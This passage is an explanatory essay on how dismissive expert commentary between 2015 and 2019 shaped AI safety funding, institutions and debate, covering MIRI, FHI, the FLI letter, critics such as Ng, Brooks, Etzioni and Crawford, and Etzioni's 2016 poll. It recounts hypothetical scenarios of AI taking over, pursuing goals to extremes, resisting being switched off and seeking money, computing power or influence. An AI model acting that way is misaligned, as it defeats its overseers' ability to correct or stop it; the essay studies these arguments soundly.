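# How dismissive expert commentary in the late 2010s shaped AI safety funding and institutions

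## What was AI safety in 2015, and what could dismissal have done to it?

AI safety is research meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. The phrase could cover anything from self-driving cars to hospital software, but the small community that used it in the early 2010s mostly worried about future systems far more capable than any that existed then. Between 2015 and 2019, many well-known AI researchers and public intellectuals said in op-eds, talks and interviews that this worry was premature, mistaken or a distraction. Their statements may have kept money and people away from a young subject, pushed the work out of universities and into nonprofits and companies, or changed very little. No known study isolates the effect, so any answer has to rely on grant records, hiring, publications and what researchers remember.

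An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety researchers focused most on the existential risk from superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. They saw it largely as a problem of alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The dismissive commentary came from credentialed people who said publicly that existential risk from AI did not yet deserve attention or money. Experts who criticised one argument for the risk but still thought it worth studying do not count as dismissive.

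A stock example of what alignment researchers worry about comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in this period, retold it in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The designers of a factory AI give it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into paperclips. The AI pursues exactly the goal it received, without malfunctioning, but that goal left out everything else people care about. "What the paper clip program lacks is a background value structure," the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said in TimesLIVE's *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015). He added that people are wrong to think only a conscious machine could be a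 threat.

Open Philanthropy listed several of the argument's weaknesses. Losing control in this way would seem to require a very broadly competent system that acts as an agent, choosing whatever action scores best on its own forecast of the consequences. Narrower tools might arrive first and change the situation. Nobody could say with confidence when any of this would happen. The foundation's staff still thought that a plausible danger with such large stakes justified preparation. A sceptic could accept every premise about paperclips and still reject the conclusion that preparation was justified.

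### The field at the end of 2014

Nearly all AI safety work in 2014 took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, according to AI Impacts' survey of budgets, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The survey estimates that they spent $1.75 million between them.

MIRI is the older of the two. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the mission of creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. At first they wanted to speed up the development of such a system, but in 2005 the staff turned to its dangers, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. The institute stayed very small.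 It had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). They relied on mathematics and formal logic and paid little attention to deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data and was then taking over the rest of AI.

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin. Anders Sandberg, a former researcher there, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that in its first years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director and worked a good deal on the ethics of human enhancement. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Even in 2014, most of its contribution was "macrostrategy", the study of which large choices matter most for humanity's long-term future.

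So the field began outside computer science departments, half of it in a nonprofit and half beside a philosophy faculty, and neither half relied on grants from government science agencies. MIRI raised $1.24 million in contributions in 2014, including about $250,000 from the Thiel Foundation, the charity of the technology investor Peter Thiel. Sandberg traces 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016 to the Oxford school that Martin endowed, and the rest to a reinsurance company and private donors. Because there was almost no academic AI safety in 2015, if dismissal did great damage to it afterwards, that damage could appear in the records only as a lack of growth, not as a collapse.

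The field was also small partly because of how it was defined. AI Impacts counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. It did not count a computer scientist who worked on verifying software for ordinary reasons, even if the results might prove useful. People and money could already pass between the nonprofits and AI companies years before the op-eds. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and another founder, Shane Legg, to Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor.

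### How it became a public subject

Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, raised the question inside the profession before it reached the newspapers. In August 2013 he chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" at IJCAI, a major AI conference, in Beijing. In *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, Joanna Bryson (2013), an AI ethics researcher and one of the speakers, described the hall as "entirely full" on a Friday afternoon, fuller than for many of the plenary lectures. The panel argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. Russell wanted AI researchers to think hard about consequences, as scientists working on biological weapons had, and to do better than the physicists did. Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car, was extremely optimistic. The turnout is evidence of curiosity, not agreement, but it suggests that many AI researchers were willing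 to hear the question two years before the dispute became public.

Russell gave the keynote at a conference that FHI hosted in Oxford that September, and in April 2014 he made the case in the press with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed later in 2014 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. It had begun in 2009 as a chapter of a book on existential risk and grew into a book of its own. Much of its argument rests on two theses that FHI researchers had already set out in papers, that high intelligence does not guarantee good conduct and that a very capable system will tend towards dangerous behaviour unless its designers take care to prevent it.

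Celebrities then began to warn about AI. At MIT in October 2014, Elon Musk guessed that AI was "our biggest existential threat", asked for regulatory oversight and said that its developers were "summoning the demon". The University of Georgia AI Institute's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) credits Musk with setting off the flurry of articles that followed. By December, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book had "the media buzzing". Hawking thought full AI "could spell the end of the human race". At the end of January 2015, Bill Gates wrote on Reddit that he did not understand why some people were not concerned. MIRI did less outreach in 2014 than the year before, and attributed the new attention to Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and two young organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)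 at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit that Tegmark had helped to found.

FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015 and released an open letter on 11 January. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed at the start, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included all three founders of DeepMind and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society. On 15 January, Musk pledged $10 million for research of the kind the letter called for, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported. The AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), in its winter issue. By then nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many AAAI Fellows.

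The letter is mildly worded. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) page, the signatories call for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls", and write that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They do not mention extinction or superintelligence. An attached list of research priorities included loss of control over advanced systems as one item among many, but Open Philanthropy could not tell how far the signatories thought they were endorsing work on it.

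The doubt was reasonable, because the signatories included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of the AI startup Vicarious. Within weeks, all four appeared in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) as experts who did not think superintelligence was imminent. They were not necessarily contradicting themselves, since a person can want reliable AI systems and still think superintelligence is remote. But because people with that view could sign, nobody can use the list of names to count the researchers who took existential risk seriously, or to sort the profession of 2015 into supporters and dismissers.

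### Slowdown, displacement or little effect

Three hypotheses about the effect of dismissal are worth testing. The slowdown hypothesis is that dismissal reduced the amount of academic safety work. The displacement hypothesis is that the work went ahead but moved to nonprofits and companies. The little-effect hypothesis is that other causes determined how much work was done and where. We would expect to see different records under each hypothesis.

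| Record | Slowdown | Displacement | Little effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Science agencies and general foundations stay away, and specialist donors do not fill the gap | Specialist donors pay where agencies will not, mostly outside ordinary university departments | Grants follow the arrival of interested donors and the supply of good applicants |
| Hiring | Few academic posts or doctoral places, with no matching growth elsewhere | Researchers leave or avoid universities and name colleagues' attitudes as a reason | Safety researchers join companies about as often as other AI researchers, for the same reasons |
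| Publications | Academic safety papers grow more slowly than papers on comparable new topics | Papers appear, but from companies and nonprofits, or outside the usual academic venues | Academic safety papers grow about as fast as those on comparable topics |

Slowdown and displacement can both be true. If dismissive commentary put ten students off a doctorate in AI safety, six might have gone to work on safety at a company and four might have taken up computer vision. Rising totals don't refute any of the hypotheses, because a field can grow quickly and still grow less than it would have without the commentary. A move into companies is also ambiguous until we know whether safety researchers moved more often than other AI researchers, and why. The years after 2023 offer another check, because several leading experts changed their minds then. If their earlier views had been holding universities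 back, academic work on safety should have sped up.

### How words could reach the work

Dismissive commentary could have affected AI safety only by changing the decisions of people with money to give, a vote to cast or a career to plan.

Private donors are one such group, provided they defer to professors. Staff at Open Philanthropy tried to work out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. They approached senior researchers and read "The Myth of AI", a discussion that Edge.org had run in response to Bostrom's book, and found the objections "largely unconvincing". They also reasoned that if experts had signed FLI's letter without thinking about loss of control, this was itself a reason for concern, because the people best placed to examine the problem were not doing so. They had been drawn to the subject partly by its neglectedness, meaning how little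 attention it got relative to its importance. Dismissal could therefore make a donor like this more likely to fund the field. But a donor who consulted the same professors and lost interest would probably not have published a long account of it, so this case is a poor guide to how other donors reacted.

At government science agencies, researchers review one another's proposals, so contempt within the profession can directly affect funding decisions. But Sandberg observes that academic funders in general prefer work that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline. FHI began with none of these, and its researchers spent part of their early years, long before 2015, on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Ridicule from a famous scientist may have made review panels more cautious than they already were.

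Students probably had the most to lose from dismissal. The professors whom journalists asked for comment belonged to the same profession that admits doctoral students, supervises them and later decides whether to hire them. The field was also short of people. MIRI started 2014 with open problems and "very few people available to do the work", and its director chose to put recruiting ahead of fundraising. About 85 people worldwide had attended one of its local workshops. In a field that small, losing a few dozen able students would have been serious, and the loss would not have shown up in any grant database.

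Peer reviewers could reject safety papers, or researchers could expect rejection and never submit. In the only relevant recollection from FHI, however, scepticism seems to have led to academic papers. Sandberg writes that FHI's researchers began to publish regularly at AI conferences partly because AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety.

Researchers could also keep doing the same work under a different label. In early 2017 AI Impacts found little outreach devoted to AI safety and attributed this largely to organisations "stepping carefully" for fear of framing the issue badly. If authors took the same care, a search for papers that mention existential risk would miss work published under a safer name. Labels were unsettled anyway, as when Bryson would have called the subject of the Beijing panel AI ethics and Russell resisted.

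### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Much of the dismissal responded to the attention AI risk was getting. The writer at Popular Science had interviewed the AI researchers for a later print story but published their replies right away because Gates had spoken. Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015) opens with the warnings from Gates, Hawking and Musk, then presents experts who disagree. "The Myth of AI" responded to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The same events also brought in money and staff. FHI's funding rose substantially after the book came out. In MIRI's *2015 in review*, Malo (2016) says that interest kept growing, and the institute thought it could afford to expand faster, because of the book and the Puerto Rico conference.

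A chart of those years would therefore show dismissal and funding rising together, even if dismissal did harm. Suppose, as a crude model, that funding F rises with public attention A and falls with dismissal D, so that F = aA − bD, and that dismissal is proportional to attention, so that D = cA. Then F = (a − bc)A. We could estimate the combined rate a − bc from the records, but not b, the harm done by each unit of dismissal. The records would look the same whether attention helped the field modestly and dismissal had no effect, or attention helped enormously and dismissal did serious harm. To distinguish these possibilities, we would need cases where dismissal varied for reasons unrelated to attention, such as two similar departments of which only one had a scornful senior professor.

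Deep learning also changed the field in these years. It made AI researchers valuable to companies, which could offer salaries and computing power that universities struggled to match. According to AI Impacts, by the end of 2016 several key safety researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, a research laboratory that Musk and others had launched the year before. Companies attracted AI researchers with no interest in existential risk for the same reasons. Deep learning also widened the gap between the older safety agendas and the rest of AI. Campos and Schiff note critics' complaint that only a minority of the people at MIRI and FHI had a background in technical AI research. A doctoral student who trained neural networks might have passed over MIRI's logic problems simply because they were too far from the student's skills.

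Open Philanthropy judged that mainstream computer science had paid little attention to the risks before FLI's 2015 letter. Sandberg remembers "sneers of derision" at many of FHI's topics in earlier years. The effect of the op-eds and interviews is only whatever they added to this older indifference. A student who avoided AI safety in 2016 may have been reacting to a famous scientist's column, or to a supervisor who had never taken an interest in the subject.

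## What did dismissive experts argue, and how were they answered?

In the late 2010s, experts made several different arguments against studying or funding AI safety. Some thought dangerous AI was too distant to work on. Others thought that machines would have no urge to take over, or that the idea of superintelligence was confused. Still others objected mainly to the attention given to AI risk, which they expected to hurt people already suffering from existing systems, or to frighten the public and distort regulation and research budgets. Several of the best-known critics found the paperclip story silly but still wanted research on making AI safe.

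### Too far off to work on

The most quotable version came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview with the website Fusion, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared working on evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Centuries from now a Martian colony might be crowded and polluted, Ng said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference a year later, while admitting that robots might some day be clever enough to worry about (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

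Ng argued that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and said of a problem that distant, "I don't know how to productively work on that."

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI Lab who had started several robotics companies, argued about the dates at greater length in his September 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017). He accepts that general intelligence in machines is possible in principle, and says he would never have entered the field otherwise. But he thinks it is much further away than most pundits do, and wonders whether people are clever enough to build it at all. He sees no prospect of programs that rewrite themselves into something smarter, because no program of 2017 could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He also complains that his opponents treat future AI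 as magic, which makes their claims impossible to refute. If someone handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, he could not guess that it needs recharging, and Brooks argues that people who imagine a machine far beyond anything they understand likewise forget that it will have limits.

MIRI had already answered an earlier blog post in which Brooks told everybody to relax. Brooks had cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI as evidence that "no one knows". He then predicted that, if we were spectacularly lucky, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes a comment by Sotala, who pointed out that if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, nobody should be confident that it is far away either. MIRI also noted that Bostrom did not think human-level AI was close.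 Bostrom thought the experts in his own survey had given too little weight to late dates.

Stuart Russell replied to Ng that preparation takes time, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an October 2019 article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*. He asked whether, if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, we would wait until 2068 to do something about it. If researchers need longer to learn how to make AI safe than dangerous AI takes to arrive, they are already late, even if it is centuries away. MIRI's example was general AI in 200 years and safe general AI in 250. Ng's conclusion follows only if the time until dangerous AI arrives is much longer than the time needed to learn how to make it safe, and nobody in 2015 had a good estimate of either.

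That answers the argument from dates, but it is a weaker answer to Ng's claim about method. Astronomers who find an asteroid can measure its path and start designing something to deflect it, whereas nobody in 2015 knew how a dangerous AI would be built. Early work shortens L only if it still applies to the systems that people eventually build. MIRI's focus on formal logic rather than deep learning is roughly the kind of waste one would expect if Ng were right. This is a reason to choose problems carefully, perhaps ones that already appear in existing systems, but it doesn't justify leaving the subject alone.

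Brooks's dates have held up poorly. Language models passed his test of reading a page of code years ago. But he had hedged more than his tone suggests. He wrote that people probably underestimate AI in the long run, and that he should perhaps keep in mind Arthur C. Clarke's warning about distinguished elderly scientists who call things impossible. He has also checked his own predictions more thoroughly than most people on either side. Since 2018 he has published an annual scorecard of his dated predictions about robotics, AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and he has promised to continue until 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

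### Machines have no urge to dominate

Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote in December 2014 that the popular fear of AI mistakenly "equates intelligence with autonomy". In his essay, published in the online magazine Backchannel and excerpted in UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compared expecting an AI to start acting for its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. The philosopher John Searle argued in his review of *Superintelligence* that a machine without consciousness has no real beliefs or desires, so it cannot intend to destroy anybody.

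Other critics blamed human psychology for the fear. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Russell quotes, thought people who predicted disaster were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In September 2019, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, by then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made an evolutionary argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that we tend to associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate others and so reproduce. But the two need not go together, since orangutans are intelligent and live largely alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. They added that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so AI has no such instinct unless somebody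 builds it in.

This argument about instincts doesn't address Russell and Bostrom's concern, though it is reasonable as a claim about animals and quite effective as a reply to Hollywood. Russell argues that a machine will try to stay switched on as a means to whatever goal it has, since "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead." It will seek money, computing power or influence for the same reason. None of this requires the machine to be conscious, so Searle's objection doesn't address the concern either.

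Russell had put the point mathematically in an earlier reply to Brooks and others, which MIRI reproduces. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* < *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible. In an invented example, a system divides ten units of land between factories, *x*, and farms, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 10. Its objective is to make *x* as large as possible, so it picks *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, since any land used for farms would reduce *x*. If people value the product *xy*, the best division is five and five, worth 25, and the system's choice is worth nothing.

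The two camps agreed on more than their tone suggests. Zador and LeCun say that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal itself. This is very nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Pinker and Russell also agreed on this in a conversation published as Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). The remaining question, which Zador and LeCun do not address, is whether a machine would seek power to achieve a goal that people gave it. They find it reassuring that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", but this alarms Russell because we are bad at saying what we want.

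Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy holds up better. A program that answers a question and stops is less likely to resist being switched off than one left to pursue an open-ended goal for weeks. Autonomy is a separate design choice, and in 2014 one could hope that developers would mostly choose against it. AI companies have since built autonomous agents on purpose, so the distinction is still correct but not very reassuring.

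### A confused idea of intelligence

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, objected to Russell's example of a superintelligent climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by getting rid of all the humans. In a New York Times op-ed, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) writes that such a machine would have better "general wisdom and social skills" than any person and yet no common sense. She doubts that this combination is possible. Human intelligence is tightly integrated with emotions, desires and a sense of self, and she suspects that many of our supposed cognitive defects are part of what makes us generally intelligent. If so, nobody will "insert" a goal into a generally intelligent machine. Its goals will develop along with its other qualities as it lives in human society, and common sense and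 social judgment will temper them.

She borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer could add fast and answered "perhaps not". Our neurons do elaborate calculations all the time, but we can't use them to add up a grocery bill. A thinking program might likewise have no access to the arithmetic in its hardware.

Brooks denied that a program could be smart enough to subvert human society "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for people. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, found the paperclip machine implausible because it would have to be primitive enough to follow one arbitrary goal and advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, went further and called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence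 has many dimensions.

Russell replies to Kelly that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's standard humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet this has not protected chimpanzees from humans. He replies to Brooks that a machine may understand perfectly well that people object to its plan and still carry it out, if the goal they gave it doesn't take their objections into account. Becoming a better driver, for example, will not make a self-driving car start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

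This answers Brooks and Calo, I think completely as far as logic goes.

 

Mitchell's objection is harder to answer because it is partly a prediction about how minds acquire goals. The orthogonality thesis concerns what could exist in principle, and a strange combination of goals and abilities could be possible but unlikely to come out of any real training process. She admits she can't prove her view. Hofstadter's example doesn't help her much either, since a person who adds slowly can use a calculator, and so can a program.

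If Mitchell is right that nobody can simply insert a goal, then Russell's picture of designers who write down the wrong objective is too simple, but the designers are hardly safer. They would have to rely on the system developing good values through an upbringing they only partly control. Excellent social judgment would not guarantee those values, since plenty of people have used theirs to do harm.

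One group of sceptics denied that superhuman AI was possible. The AI100 project's report *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* states that superhuman robots are not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure, and complains that the report gives no evidence. In 2016, Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, gave a historical example of an eminent expert being badly wrong about what is possible in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Ernest Rutherford called energy from atoms "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later. This example doesn't show how often experts make such mistakes.

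### A distraction from present harms

In June 2016, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in The New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that the hand-wringing over superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her argument did not depend on superintelligence being impossible or remote. She wrote that developers were building sexism, racism and other discrimination into the algorithms that sort people and advertise to them, and that those algorithms might already be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. In her closing passage, which Boing Boing quotes, she wrote that the loudest voices of concern belonged to affluent white men, for whom an artificial apex predator might well be the biggest threat, but that for people who already face marginalisation or bias, "the threats are here."

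In October 2016, Crawford and Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Zador and LeCun also said that the Terminator scenario distracts from weapons, lost jobs and inequality. Calo quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who complained that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world.

Whether this is right depends on what the two subjects compete for. Competition for newspaper space and politicians' time is much more plausible than competition for researchers or money. An official who has one meeting a month about AI can use it to discuss the dangers of advanced AI or facial recognition. But moving MIRI's whole technical staff to work on biased algorithms in 2016 would have made little difference to that field. Musk pledged the largest gift because he was afraid of advanced AI, and it's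 hard to imagine the same money going to audits of sentencing software if he had been less afraid.

Working out how to stop a system from gaming a badly chosen objective would help both Crawford's side and Russell's. Russell's example of a machine pursuing the wrong objective is a social media algorithm that learns to get more clicks by manipulating what people want. Brooks dismissed the paperclip machine but accepted that advertising software has a mild version of the same problem when it keeps showing people flights to a city after they have bought a ticket.

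Crawford's complaint about priorities therefore still holds for public attention. It leaves open whether the long-term risk is real, and someone who fully agreed with her op-ed could still want a modest research programme on that risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) takes roughly this position, with most effort going to urgent risks and some to understanding the existential one. Calo has since become less accommodating, writing in the magazine Undark that treating AI as an existential threat raises the status of the people closest to the technology and suggests easier rules for them to follow.

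### Fear, regulation and research money

Critics also worried about what a frightened public would do. Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions "often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI", such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, in a public quarrel with Musk, said that people who argued against AI were arguing against safer cars. Brooks scoffed at "chicken little" calls to regulate research and knowledge, and recommended Etzioni's 2017 op-ed on regulating the uses of AI instead.

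Etzioni supported some regulation of AI, as the title of his 2018 article *Should AI Technology be Regulated? Yes, and Here's How* shows. The leading advocates of AI safety, in turn, were generally not calling for a halt to research at the time. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the sceptics' articles repeatedly made two points, that human-level AI is nowhere near and that anyone demanding a ban on AI research is an idiot. He agreed with both and said that the movement's leaders did too.

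Russell and Dafoe answer the complaint about benefits by saying that nobody accuses nuclear engineers of ignoring cheap electricity when they study meltdowns. Russell adds in the 2019 article that accidents did the nuclear industry more harm than any warning. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity each year as it did just before Chernobyl. The comparison doesn't entirely favour him, because accidents in three places held back reactors everywhere partly through public fear, and Etzioni and Brooks wanted to avoid that kind of fear.

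Very few of these public statements mention research money. Crawford's op-ed does so most plainly, saying that warnings from Musk and Bostrom "have attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences", which was true. Calo's essay, which he posted as a draft in August 2017 and published that December, contains the most explicit warning, but it is about funding for other AI research. He writes that devoting disproportionate attention and resources to an AI apocalypse "could discourage investment in research on AI's present social impacts." He calls this danger an "AI Policy Winter", a phrase he borrows from the information scientist Solon Barocas.

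Calo's footnote to that sentence cites the *Nature* comment that he and Crawford had written the year before, and quotes its line about distracted researchers. He gives no figures for grants lost or diverted, so his claim about funding rests on an earlier opinion of his own, which was about attention. Calo was also worried about money for social research. Neither he nor Crawford asked funders to turn down proposals on alignment, though a programme officer could have read them that way.

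### Experts on both sides

Much of the commentary relied on credentials as well as arguments. In May 2015, the writer Ramez Naam opened Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* by observing that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers. He then quoted four people who were: Etzioni, LeCun, Ng and Michael Littman of Brown University. Brooks and Calo also observed that those raising the alarm were not AI researchers.

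Alexander's article was a direct answer to Naam. It lists ten living researchers, all senior and well regarded, who had made strong statements about extreme risk or the near arrival of superintelligence. They include Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was known for advanced neural networks, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the main textbook on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. Alexander adds Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good as historical cases. His criteria were loose enough to include people who expected superintelligence soon but were not very worried about it, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed robots as humanity's heirs. The list is still enough to refute the claim that no real expert was concerned, but neither it nor Naam's four examples can establish how common concern was. Etzioni tried to settle that question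 with a poll in 2016, and Dafoe and Russell disputed his reading of the results.

The critics differed a good deal in how much they dismissed. Littman called fears of computers turning on us unrealistic, but said that worries about trading algorithms crashing the economy or power grids overreacting should be central to AI development. Etzioni co-wrote a widely read paper on long-term AI safety in 1994, according to the forum post *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*. The table sorts the main critics by what they rejected and what they conceded.

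| Critic | Rejected | Granted or supported | Was existential risk worth attention then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Working now on AI that turns evil | Possible in the distant future; concern about jobs | No |
| Brooks | Superintelligence soon; proofs that AI shares human goals | General AI possible in principle | No |
| Etzioni | Machines that form their own purposes | Regulation of AI in use | Hardly |
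| Zador and LeCun | An accidental takeover | Concern about weapons, jobs and failures in critical systems | No |
| Mitchell | Superintelligence as a basis for policy | Speculation about alignment is "fine" | As speculation only |
| Crawford | The priority given to superintelligence | Work on discrimination by existing systems | Not ahead of present harms |
| Calo | Disproportionate attention and resources | "Some thought and debate" if there is any risk | Yes, a little |

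Brooks is the only one of them who criticized alignment research in any detail. He thought some researchers had found an intellectually interesting problem and used their prominence to promote it as urgent. He called mathematical proof that an AI shares human goals "a vain hope", since large teams working for years cannot prove that even a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers. He added that people have lived with horses for thousands of years without a single theorem about them. His point about proof is a good one, but a researcher could accept it and still study alignment by experiment.

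### Was the scepticism a form of denial?

The debate was heated on both sides. When Bostrom addressed the AAAI's 2016 conference, he was more controversial than any speaker in recent memory, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence*. Later that year Etzioni quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, then apologised for doing so. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, argued that AI was no existential threat. Torres (2017) called his argument "a jumble of misconstrued ideas" in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*. Russell accused his colleagues of "denial", which he attributed to tribalism, an instinct to defend the field together when outsiders seem to be attacking it.

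Seth Baum, who runs a think tank on global catastrophes, examined scepticism about superintelligence in two papers in 2018. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, he compared it with the doubt industries encouraged about tobacco, global warming and industrial chemicals. He concluded that most of it was honest disagreement, but that companies might later promote it to avoid regulation. He thought they would probably succeed, because the subject is so uncertain and sceptics are easy to find. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, he drew on psychology to argue that false beliefs are hard to correct once they have spread, so preventing them is worth more effort.

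Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classified the objections in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) and returned to them with Vemir Ambartsoumean in a longer survey in 2023. He writes as an advocate who has long argued that people may be unable to control advanced AI, and he ends the 2021 paper with ways to reduce scepticism among AI researchers. The 2023 survey assumes that the objections are mistaken, since it sorts them by the kind of faulty thinking behind them. Both papers are useful as catalogues, but not for judging whether Mitchell or Etzioni had a point.

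The comparison with organised denial is weak for these years. Tobacco companies paid people to cast doubt on a large body of evidence about deaths that had already happened. The AI sceptics were disputing a forecast about machines that did not exist, and they argued under their own names and contradicted one another. Brooks thought general AI possible in principle, while the AI100 report expressed doubt that superhuman robots were possible. Commercial interest is still a fair concern, since Ng worked for Baidu and LeCun for Facebook, and neither company stood to gain from public alarm about AI. The same concern applies on the other side to MIRI and FHI, which depended on donors who took the danger seriously. Commercial interest explains little about the position of Mitchell, a university professor with no obvious stake in whether people feared superintelligence.

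## Did most AI researchers share the dismissal?

Most AI researchers in the late 2010s agreed with the sceptics that superintelligence was decades away or more. Far fewer agreed that it posed no danger, and only about one in eight wanted society to put less effort into safety. These findings come from a few surveys whose organisers asked different people different questions and often had their own views about the right answer. Etzioni ran one of them, and the argument over his poll shows how easily people can mistake an opinion about when superintelligence will arrive for an opinion about whether it is dangerous.

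### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, senior people whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The survey had one question, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

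MIT Technology Review published the results that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Nobody had asked the Fellows whether superintelligence was a threat. Etzioni combined the last two groups, which total 92.5%, and described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He then treated a danger that distant as no danger. Others repeated the claim in that form. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* gives the answer "Not much" and cites the 92%.

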